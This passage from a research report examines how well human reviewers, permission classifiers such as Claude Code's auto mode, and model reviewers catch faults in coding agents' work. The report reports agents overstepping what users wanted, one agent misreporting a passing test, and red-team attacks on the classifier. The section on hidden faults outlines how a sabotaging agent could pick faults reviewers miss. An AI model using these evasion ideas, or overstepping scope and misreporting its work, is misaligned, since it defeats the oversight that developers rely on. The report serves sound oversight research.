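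This happened even though the researchers had just interviewed all of them about security. But the participants chose different tasks and the model wrote different code for each, so two in fourteen is not a catch rate like those in the planted-fault experiments. One engineer was satisfied with the result in the session but said it would not have been good enough at work.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code more carefully when they are told that an AI wrote it. The researchers used a camera to track the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short files. People had written all the files, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. The same passage carried the label for some reviewers but not for others, so any difference came from the label rather than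 the code.

Reviewers spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer on complex ones. For one 25-line passage, this meant about 15 extra seconds. Many reviewers said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as before, which Khojah and colleagues use as a measure of thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

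Machine-written reviews do not clearly help human reviewers find the most serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places, and they found more minor issues, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time.

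### What slipped past the reviewers of Chromium OS

Experiments with short changes and unfamiliar code don't show how experienced reviewers perform on their own project. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied this in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebook laptops. They compared 516 reviews in which someone spotted a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved a change later found to contain one.

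The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so 516 in 890 is not the share of all defects that reviewers caught. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for security terms and checking the results by hand, and the missed ones by tracing security bugs the project had since fixed back to the changes that introduced them. The comparison can still show how caught and missed defects differ.

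| Type of defect (selection) | Reviews that found it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory area | 65 | 17 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
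| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to find defects they can recognise from a few lines of code, and to miss those that show only when the program runs or that require an understanding of much more of it. For example, a reviewer can spot a call to a dangerous function in one line, but to see that a user can open someone else's file, the reviewer has to know who should have access and where the program checks it. Some of the practitioners Braz and Bacchelli surveyed likewise said it was hard to spot how separate parts of the code interact.

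The method probably exaggerates the contrast. The search terms included the names of several dangerous functions, which made comments about them easy to find. A dangerous call that reviewers missed would enter the other group only if someone later reported it as a security bug. But the 2021 experiment does not have this weakness, since the researchers knew who had received which fault. People in it also did much better with a fault they could recognise on sight.

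Paul and colleagues also identified nine features of a review that helped distinguish reviews that found the defect from those that missed it. The strongest was the number of directories the change touched. The more it touched, the less likely reviewers were to find the defect. They were also less likely to find it in a file with a long history of changes, or one that had already attracted many comments in the same review. They were more likely to find it when the review took longer, when the code was more complex and when the reviewer had often reviewed that file before. If the author had presented the change as a bug fix, the odds of finding the defect were about four and a half times as high. The number of reviewers made no measurable difference.

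Reviewers also found more faults when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. Paul and colleagues suggest that they had learned each other's weaknesses. It is doubtful that people learn an agent's weaknesses this way, since frequent users of agents had no advantage in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

In Chromium OS, reviewers with more reviews behind them were less likely to spot a security defect, whereas in the experiment on holiday software, people who reviewed code often did better. The two results may be compatible. Everyone in the experiment had a single change to read, so a heavy workload could not have put frequent reviewers at a disadvantage. Paul and colleagues suggest that the Chromium OS reviewers with the most reviews may have been tired or short of time, or that general reviewing does not teach the skills needed for security. If workload is the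 cause, experienced reviewers will not remain good when agents give them many more changes to read.

### Faults that someone has hidden

All these studies of code concern mistakes, or planted faults that imitate mistakes. An author who wanted a fault to survive review could choose a kind that people miss, such as a missing condition, which leaves no suspicious line to notice, or a flaw that arises only from the interaction of two distant files. The faulty code would pass the tests that the reviewer can see, because people treat a passed test as a reason to stop looking.

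An average catch rate is a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch sabotage. In the experiment with silent faults, participants caught 39% overall, but the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A saboteur who knew this would use the fault from the hardest task every time. Similarly, Anthropic's testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands, and an agent trying to do harm could make its commands harder to spot by putting them in a script with an innocent name.

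Some deliberate faults may be easier to find than mistakes. A login check that accepts a second, secret password needs extra code that has no innocent explanation, so a reviewer who reads it has good reason to object, even without special training. But logic sabotage need not add any code. If an agent deliberately leaves the lower limit out of the refund check, the code is the same as if it had forgotten the limit, and reviewers will catch it at the same rate. Detection rates for accidental faults therefore apply directly to sabotage that copies an ordinary mistake, but they are better read as upper limits for sabotage designed to escape notice.

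There is little direct evidence. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which backdoors written into the structure of simple AI models were hard to detect, and adds that they are harder to detect in complex ones. This is specialised code, so ordinary business software might be easier to check. But the unchecked number was an unfamiliar fault, and only 7 of the 52 people who had missed it found it once they knew that something was wrong. Telling reviewers to distrust an agent is therefore unlikely to be enough if they don't know what its sabotage would look like.

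A team can keep out some faults without finding them by refusing changes that are too hard to follow. Paul and colleagues recommend avoiding changes scattered over many directories where possible, which would make it harder to hide a flaw across distant files. This rule would not expose the faulty refund check, where the missing condition would have fitted on one line.

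## Tests of automated checks that take the human reader's place

Teams that stop reading what agents produce seldom rely on containment alone. Many also have another model judge each command or code change in a person's place. Claude Code's auto mode does this for commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers.

A sandbox compares a folder or an address with a list and gives the same answer every time. A model used as a check can consider what an action means, so it could object to a refund of −50 euros even when the agent has permission to use every file involved. In that respect it resembles review more than containment. But it can be wrong on any case, including one it got right the day before. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's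 check three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### How auto mode judges a command

Suppose the agent working on the shop's refund feature opens a web page about a payment library. Before the agent receives the page, a program called a probe scans it for prompt injection, meaning planted instructions meant to take control of the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the probe leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning to distrust the page and keep to what the user asked for.

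Claude Code normally lets the agent read files, edit ordinary files in the project folder, and run commands that match a narrow rule the developer has written, all without any check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to auto mode's classifier.

The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad decision, and withholds the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text cannot influence the classifier directly. But without this information, if a developer writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4512, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

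The check has two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its configuration guide. It must never allow some actions, whatever the user says. The built-in rule of this kind covers sending private data or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Other rules block destructive actions unless the user has asked for exactly that action. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks it to do so on a named branch, but not if the user only asks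 it to "clean up the repo".

After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. An unattended run has nobody to ask. Anthropic's engineers originally described ending such a run at that point, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working. Unattended runs therefore continue without returning to human judgement.

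None of this replaces code review. The agent can write the faulty refund check without the classifier evaluating it, because the check is an ordinary edit in the project folder. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own. But it lets the agent push code directly to the project's main branch unless the code-hosting service forbids this. So the project's settings determine whether anyone has to read the refund check.

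### What the tests of auto mode measured

Anthropic's engineers tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark by the user as consent. The engineers call auto mode a great improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

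Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on worse behaviour by spending two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Apollo had shown to Anthropic as well as others it had withheld, so the withheld attacks are better evidence. Among those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

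Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises questions that the exercise left open. One is whether a check should act when an agent introduces a risky change, or only when someone runs or publishes it. Acting early blocks more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the harm. Another question is what counts as informed consent from a user whose agent works for days.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times per model. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent tests, however, and if each scenario is counted only once, a model that fails on about 4% of such scenarios would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

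The result is also weak evidence about the check itself, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off. The effect of a check is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the agent had full access and in 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. Later that August, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's report of a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode, and agreed with the researcher that unattended agents should run in a sandbox.

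Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to such use of their data. The model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

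Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks, habits or skills. Counting only flagged sessions can also create a gap between the modes even when serious harm is equally common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm and are flagged. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because long unattended runs produce more minor trouble, serious harm appears in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions in each group.

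The grading is another weakness. The classifier's usual mistake is to treat a vague remark as consent. A grading model that made the same mistake would record the resulting harm as something the user had requested and leave it out of the auto mode figure. It would misread some manual sessions too, but the harms in those had not already got past a classifier with the same weakness. The direction of the result agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, which had a sounder design, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

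### When nobody has stated the limits

Auto mode does much worse when the user's request doesn't state its limits. Yang and colleagues gave 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Many requests didn't mention a restriction that the benchmark enforced, such as allowing the agent to delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's checks approved 54% of the actions that broke such restrictions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checks blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so they barely distinguished the two.

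*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already tested an earlier version of auto mode on the same tasks and found that 81% of out-of-scope actions went through. This was partly because the classifier does not judge edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything. It also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did judge. Both studies used a deliberately ambiguous benchmark, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

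Of the 143 forbidden actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The classifier can only infer whose files the request was about, which a user who looks at a prompt at least knows. Using a more powerful model as the checker did not help in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, it reduced misses only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the software treats as a block.

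Stating the agent's limits in each request helped the checks a great deal. Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying which files, jobs or services the agent was allowed to touch, then reran the checks on the same recorded actions.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
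| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action. But the sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A hurried developer's instructions would not always be. A clear rule also did not guarantee that a forbidden action would be blocked. In one round, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that little could go wrong.

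### Models as code reviewers

In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi submitted seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code to a preview of GitHub's automated reviewer (*GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, 2025). It made fewer than 20 comments in total, most of them about spelling or minor style points. Automated code review has improved quickly since then, so this result is now only of historical interest.

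*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) later tested whether models can find the flaws in their own code. Five models wrote programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks. The researchers then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, to prove that particular inputs would trigger a fault. Typically, a program multiplied two numbers to work out how much memory to reserve, and a large enough input made the result overflow, so the program reserved too little. The researchers returned 89 of the proven cases to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised the fault in 70 (79%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Six ordinary scanning tools together had found 2 of 90 proven cases.

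A model may therefore write a flaw that it can recognise when asked, which makes even self-review useful. But every program in this test contained a vulnerability, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool selected the flaws, and comparing tools on flaws that this one finds was bound to favour it. The models tested are older than those now in use, which probably do better.

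The instruction to look for security flaws matters when comparing these models with people. After Braz and colleagues warned their reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, 81% had found the SQL injection, about the same as the models' 79%, but only 32% had found the unchecked number. The models were tested on flaws with a recognisable form, like the SQL injection, so their score may not carry over to a missing business rule.

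In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three AI reviewers, which caught between 85 and 91% of the bugs that other AI models had planted.

Flaws that depend on what a business intends are probably harder for agents to find. In the benchmark of real business-logic flaws described earlier, agents succeeded in only about 15% of their attempts, though they were searching whole programs, and a reviewer reading a single change might do better. In the invented example of 10,000 changes, human reviewers left 36 of the 60 faults in the output. An automated reviewer would leave about 13 if it caught 79% of them, and about 51 if it caught 15%. A team that looked only at the higher rate would conclude that it could stop reading changes, even though its own faults might mostly be of the kind that models miss.

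Reviewers can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had each model review both sets. The reviewer could not run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected one, and the researchers ran hidden tests on the result. The counts below follow from their paired comparisons.

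| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Passing after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 of 116 |
| Claude | GPT | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 of 116 |
| GPT | GPT | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 of 116 |
| GPT | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 of 116 |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%. GPT's review made Claude's programs worse overall. A reviewer that only comments does less harm than one that rewrites, provided someone evaluates the comments, but then the team again needs the human reader it was trying to do without.

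Records from real projects show how teams use automated reviewers, but not how many faults those reviewers catch. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined GitHub pull requests, mostly written by agents. Of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, 45.2% were merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Of the pull requests that only agents had commented on, 98 were closed without merging. In 60% of those, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything substantial, judging by keywords and a manual check.

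Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents should support people, not replace them. Their merge rates don't establish this, because a reviewer that rightly objected to bad code would also lower the merge rate. People may also comment mainly on changes they already want, leaving the unwanted ones to agents. The researchers didn't count the faults in the merged code. The noise in the agents' comments is better evidence, since a developer who has to find one useful comment among ten may stop reading them, much as people stop reading permission prompts.

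### When author and reviewer share a model

A model that reviews its own code may misunderstand the task in the same way twice because its training is the same, whereas a colleague has a different education and different habits. If the agent assumed that refunds are always positive, a fresh copy of the same model may assume it too and not notice what the code leaves out.

The benefit of adding a second automated reviewer depends on how much its misses overlap with the first's. If the first reviewer catches 80% of 60 faults, 12 remain. A second reviewer with the same catch rate and unrelated misses would leave about 2. One that missed exactly the same faults would leave all 12 while making the team more confident in the output.

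Real reviewers fall between these extremes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. None of the records of the same-model reviews included the model's original output, and Song left out one run whose origin was doubtful.

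The other company's model may have done better because it was a stronger reviewer, rather than because it was a different model from Claude. Pairing it with Claude did not find significantly more errors than using it twice, and a cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and on those Claude's review of its own work scored higher than the outside models' reviews on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided.

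Xiang and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. Claude repaired more of GPT's failing programs than GPT did, but Claude was also the better programmer. Its unreviewed solutions passed more tests than GPT's did after Claude had reviewed them. The two reviewers did equally well on Claude's ten failures, but ten cases are too few to conclude much from. Neither study supports choosing a weaker reviewer just because another company made it.

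Models from two companies may also make the same mistakes. Song cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among larger and more accurate models. The questions were mostly multiple-choice and very different from code review, but the results are a reason to doubt that using a second vendor's model makes two checks independent. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggested that adding a person may not make the checks independent either.

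### What ordinary tests can add

An ordinary test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Fatigue and excuses don't affect the outcome, and a well-written test gives the same result every time. Testing also shows what the program actually does, which reading cannot. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, tests revealed which working programs a plausible-looking review had broken.

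*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, found that Claude Code and Codex ran the project's tests before finishing in all 288 steps with readable records. But a passing test shows only that the code works for the cases it covers. In another task in the comparison, the agent OpenCode reported that its one test passed, while its code failed all three of the researchers' hidden tests.

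*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than those people write, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding into both. The shop's agent tested refunds of 50 and 150 euros because it was thinking of refunds as positive amounts, and more tests of the same sort would all have passed.

Tests from another source can break this link. Before the agent starts work, someone who knows the shop's accounts could write a test for a refund of −50, or require that total refunds on an order never fall below zero and have a program check this with thousands of amounts. That person has to understand refunds but doesn't have to read the agent's code. The agent must not be able to change these tests. Claude Code's classifier has a rule against deleting or disabling tests that guard security, such as those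 for login or access control. A test of the refund total would not obviously fall under that rule, so the shop would do better to use a sandbox that prevents the agent from changing the test.

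## Records of how much agent output people still read

Reviewers can only catch faults in changes they open. In experiments with planted faults, reviewers are given the change to read, so the results can't show how often people open changes at work. GitHub records the comments, approvals and dates of every pull request in public projects, and several research teams have used these records to find out how much agent output people still look at. Private company code is harder to study, and most of the figures on it come from firms that sell tools to programmers.

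### A count from early 2025

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. The sample came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, mostly submitted between January and July 2025. Among those examined, 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or a machine, and only 15.9% had any human participant.

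They then compared agents' changes with people's changes in the projects for which they had both. The percentages below follow from the counts in their table. (Their text gives a higher figure for mixed review, which does not match those counts.)

| Who reviewed the change | Agent changes, all projects | Agent changes, shared projects | Human changes, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
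| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participant | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared projects, people took part in almost the same share of agent changes as human changes. The high overall figure comes from the other projects, where the data include no human changes for comparison. Subtracting the shared projects from the totals shows that 74% of the agent changes in the other projects had no recorded review, and only 10% had a human participant. In some of these projects, one person may be working with an agent and have no colleague to ask for a review.

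People took part in reviewing agent changes about as often as human changes, but they said less about the code. In the shared projects, about 26% of their comments on agent changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to repair a failing test, compared with under 2% on human changes. Excluding these instructions and other commands to automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change.

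### Reading that leaves no trace

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer may have read and approved it silently. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code in an editor before submitting it. The share of changes that nobody read could therefore be well below 61.4%. The share that someone read carefully could be below 15.9%, because a comment saying only "lgtm" or "thanks" counts as human participation.

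It is also hard to tell which changes came from agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the files that set up servers and networks, and identifies 10,779 "disclosed" agent pull requests and 27,842 "silent" ones. A study that recognised only disclosed agent work would have treated 72% of these pull requests as human. When records show agents and people receiving similar treatment, one reason may be that some of the "human" changes came from agents.

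In the same data, projects merged 87.4% of the silent agent changes and 78.9% of the human ones. But when the researchers compared changes within the same project and adjusted for size, type and date, the silent agent changes were 4 percentage points less likely than human ones to be merged. Agents had apparently submitted more of their work to projects that accept most of what they receive.

### Review coverage recovered

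Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had received changes from both agents and people, and collected pull requests up to February 2026 from the 2,860 they could retrieve. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent changes that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for changes written by people, which stayed at about 14%.

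The earlier figure is consistent with the count by Duma and colleagues, which covers roughly the same months. Their 61.4% therefore probably describes an early phase, and it is too old to cite as the current state of review.

Even in that phase, a minority of projects did most of the unreviewed merging. In every month, the median project merged almost none of its agent changes without human review. Among projects with agent changes, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Some projects may have become stricter, but more careful projects may also have started using agents later, which would lower this share even if no project changed its habits.

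Projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think the projects were sorting agents' changes by perceived risk. A faulty test doesn't harm customers directly, but it can hide a fault that does, and a team that reads less code relies more on its tests.

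### Who counts as a reviewer

In these figures, a change counts as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is the developer who submitted it. For an agent change, this is usually the developer who instructed the agent. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who took part for each project, then averaged across projects over the whole period.

| People in the discussion | Agent changes | Human changes |
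|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same records support opposite conclusions about independent review, depending on who counts as the author of an agent's change. If the author is the developer who ran the agent, somebody else looked at 25.4% of agent changes and 48.0% of human ones, so independent review has roughly halved. If the author is the agent, the developer counts as an independent reader, and the share for agent changes rises to 65.5%.

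The better reading depends on what the review is for. An operator reading the shop's refund check for the first time might notice that it has no lower limit, because someone else, in effect, wrote the line. But if the operator also assumes that refunds are always positive, a colleague would be more likely to notice. If the review is meant to stop one insider from slipping in malicious code, an agent and its operator still count as one person.

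*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by counting only formal reviews by someone other than the submitter. Its data are also newer, running to June 2026, and cover 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that develop AI. In that month, another person reviewed 71% of merged changes with visible signs of AI use and 79% of other merged changes. Repositories with many changes dominate these averages. Weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors instead gives 78% for both groups.

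Bodkin and colleagues use the term "fleet operators" for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, because such volumes point to automation. In June 2026, another person reviewed only 20% of these accounts' changes. The researchers did not check how much of this work came from AI, so the low rate shows how projects treat bulk submissions, not necessarily how they treat agents.

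In their monthly counts, the share of merged changes that another person reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026 across all accounts. Without the bulk accounts, it was 77% in both periods. Most people kept reviewing as before, but a few bulk accounts, whose changes people seldom review, went from making about 5% of merged changes to 15%.

The number of unread changes can also grow while the percentage stays steady. Changes merged without review by another person rose from about 4,000 to 16,000 a month, partly because more repositories were active. If each unread change is equally likely to contain a fault, four times as many faults get through unread, even among teams whose habits have barely changed.

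### Longer changes with fewer comments

Most accounts kept their reviewers, but the reviewers wrote fewer comments per changed line. By June 2026, people's comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for changes without visible AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced attention.

By their counts, a reviewed change averaged about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026 it averaged about 600 lines without visible AI use and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. The rest of the fall in comments per line comes from the changes getting longer.

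Length alone is a weak sign of inattention, because line counts include generated files that nobody normally reads. If an agent adds 500 lines of generated settings to a 100-line fix, the number of comments per line falls even if the reviewer studies the fix as carefully as before. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, a reviewer who spends the same time on the change gives each line less attention.

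Other records show people putting more effort into reviewing agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

Researchers disagree about whether agent changes attract more comments than human changes. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agent changes receive more comments on average and merge faster. Agarwal and colleagues also found that they merge faster, but half of them received no review comments, compared with 38% of human changes. AI reviewers may explain some of the disagreement, since they wrote 72% of the comments on agent changes in the shared projects that Duma and colleagues examined.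 A count that combines human and AI comments can be high even when people wrote few of them.

### Whether reviewers get used to agents

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked how individual reviewers changed as they gained experience with agents, using 11,429 reviews in the AIDev data by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only leave comments. The paper ordered the reviews by how many each reviewer had already done. Between the earliest tenth and the latest, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

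The effect is smaller in a simpler comparison between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

This result and the recovery that Agarwal and colleagues found can both be true, though they appear to conflict. Agarwal's team measured how many changes received any human review, while the other team measured what people did once they had started a review. The periods also barely overlap, since the reviewers' approval rates come from January to July 2025 and the recovery took place mainly after that.

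An invented example shows how the two trends combine. Suppose agents submit 100 faulty changes. At first people review 50 of them and catch 40% of the faults in those, so they stop 20. Later they review 88 but read less closely. If they now catch 30%, they stop about 26 and the project is safer. If they catch only 15%, they stop about 13 and the project is less safe despite the extra reviews. They need to catch about 23% to stop 20 again. The GitHub records contain the number of reviews but not the share of faults that reviewers catch.

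Approval would also rise if the agents' code got better. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more often, request fewer changes and write fewer comments, even while reading every line as carefully as before. The agents in the data received updates during 2025, so this is a serious possibility.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than learned trust does. They found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and they argue that someone who had merely learned to trust good code would still inspect it as deeply. But comments reflect objections more than how closely someone read. A reviewer who carefully reads 200 correct lines may have nothing to write, so the link between more approvals and fewer comments would appear under either explanation.

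Their other checks rule out some alternatives. The typical agent change did not get smaller, so size did not make later changes easier to review. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Neither check rules out that agent code improved. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which might mean that the reviewers had changed or that the agents were all improving together.

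The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time passing, and found that experience mattered more. The two are hard to separate because each new review adds experience and also comes later in the year, and some people contributed as few as ten reviews.

The median delay before review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. GitHub measures this delay from when the pull request is opened, so most of it may be time spent waiting in a queue rather than time a reviewer spent reading the change.

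### What the comments themselves show

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a September 2026 follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang tested whether fading attention shows in the way reviewers write. They analysed 10,104 comments that the 400 reviewers had left on agents' code. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the wording was, how often a comment named specific code, files or lines, and whether it asked a question or requested an action. One might expect a tired reviewer to drift from "rename this function and handle the empty list" towards "looks fine".

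They confirmed the rise in approvals, which they describe as small, but none of the four measures showed a steady decline. Comments also stayed about the same length, averaging 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments stayed about as specific and useful as before.

This makes it less likely that people had stopped paying attention altogether, but it doesn't settle the question, because the comments come only from reviews in which someone found something to say. If a reviewer studied one change in five and commented on it precisely, then approved the other four after a glance, the wording of the comments would still look healthy.

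Yu, Liu and Zhang used a language model to compare comments by meaning and found that each reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones more than chance would explain. But the reviewers changed in different directions. Some of the difference may come from the code, since someone who reviews login pages in spring and payment code in summer will write about different things.

To distinguish habituation from better code, researchers would need to know how many faults remained in the changes that people approved. They could plant faults at intervals during ordinary work, as in the experiments on human reviewers, and see whether the catch rate falls. Neither study of the 400 reviewers includes such a measure.

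### Faults that someone came back to fix

Faults that surface after a merge give a rough idea of what review missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, September 2026) searched popular AIDev projects for agents' changes that were followed by a bug fix that was merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Two people judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one in a sample of these pairs, and a language model judged the rest. One of the researchers checked 60 of the fixes that the model had accepted and found that it was right about 54.

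Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% were followed by a possible fix, but only 4.5% by one that passed this test. Over a shorter period that covered both agent and human changes, 3.68% of agent changes and 2.34% of human changes needed a confirmed fix, a difference of about 13 per thousand. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

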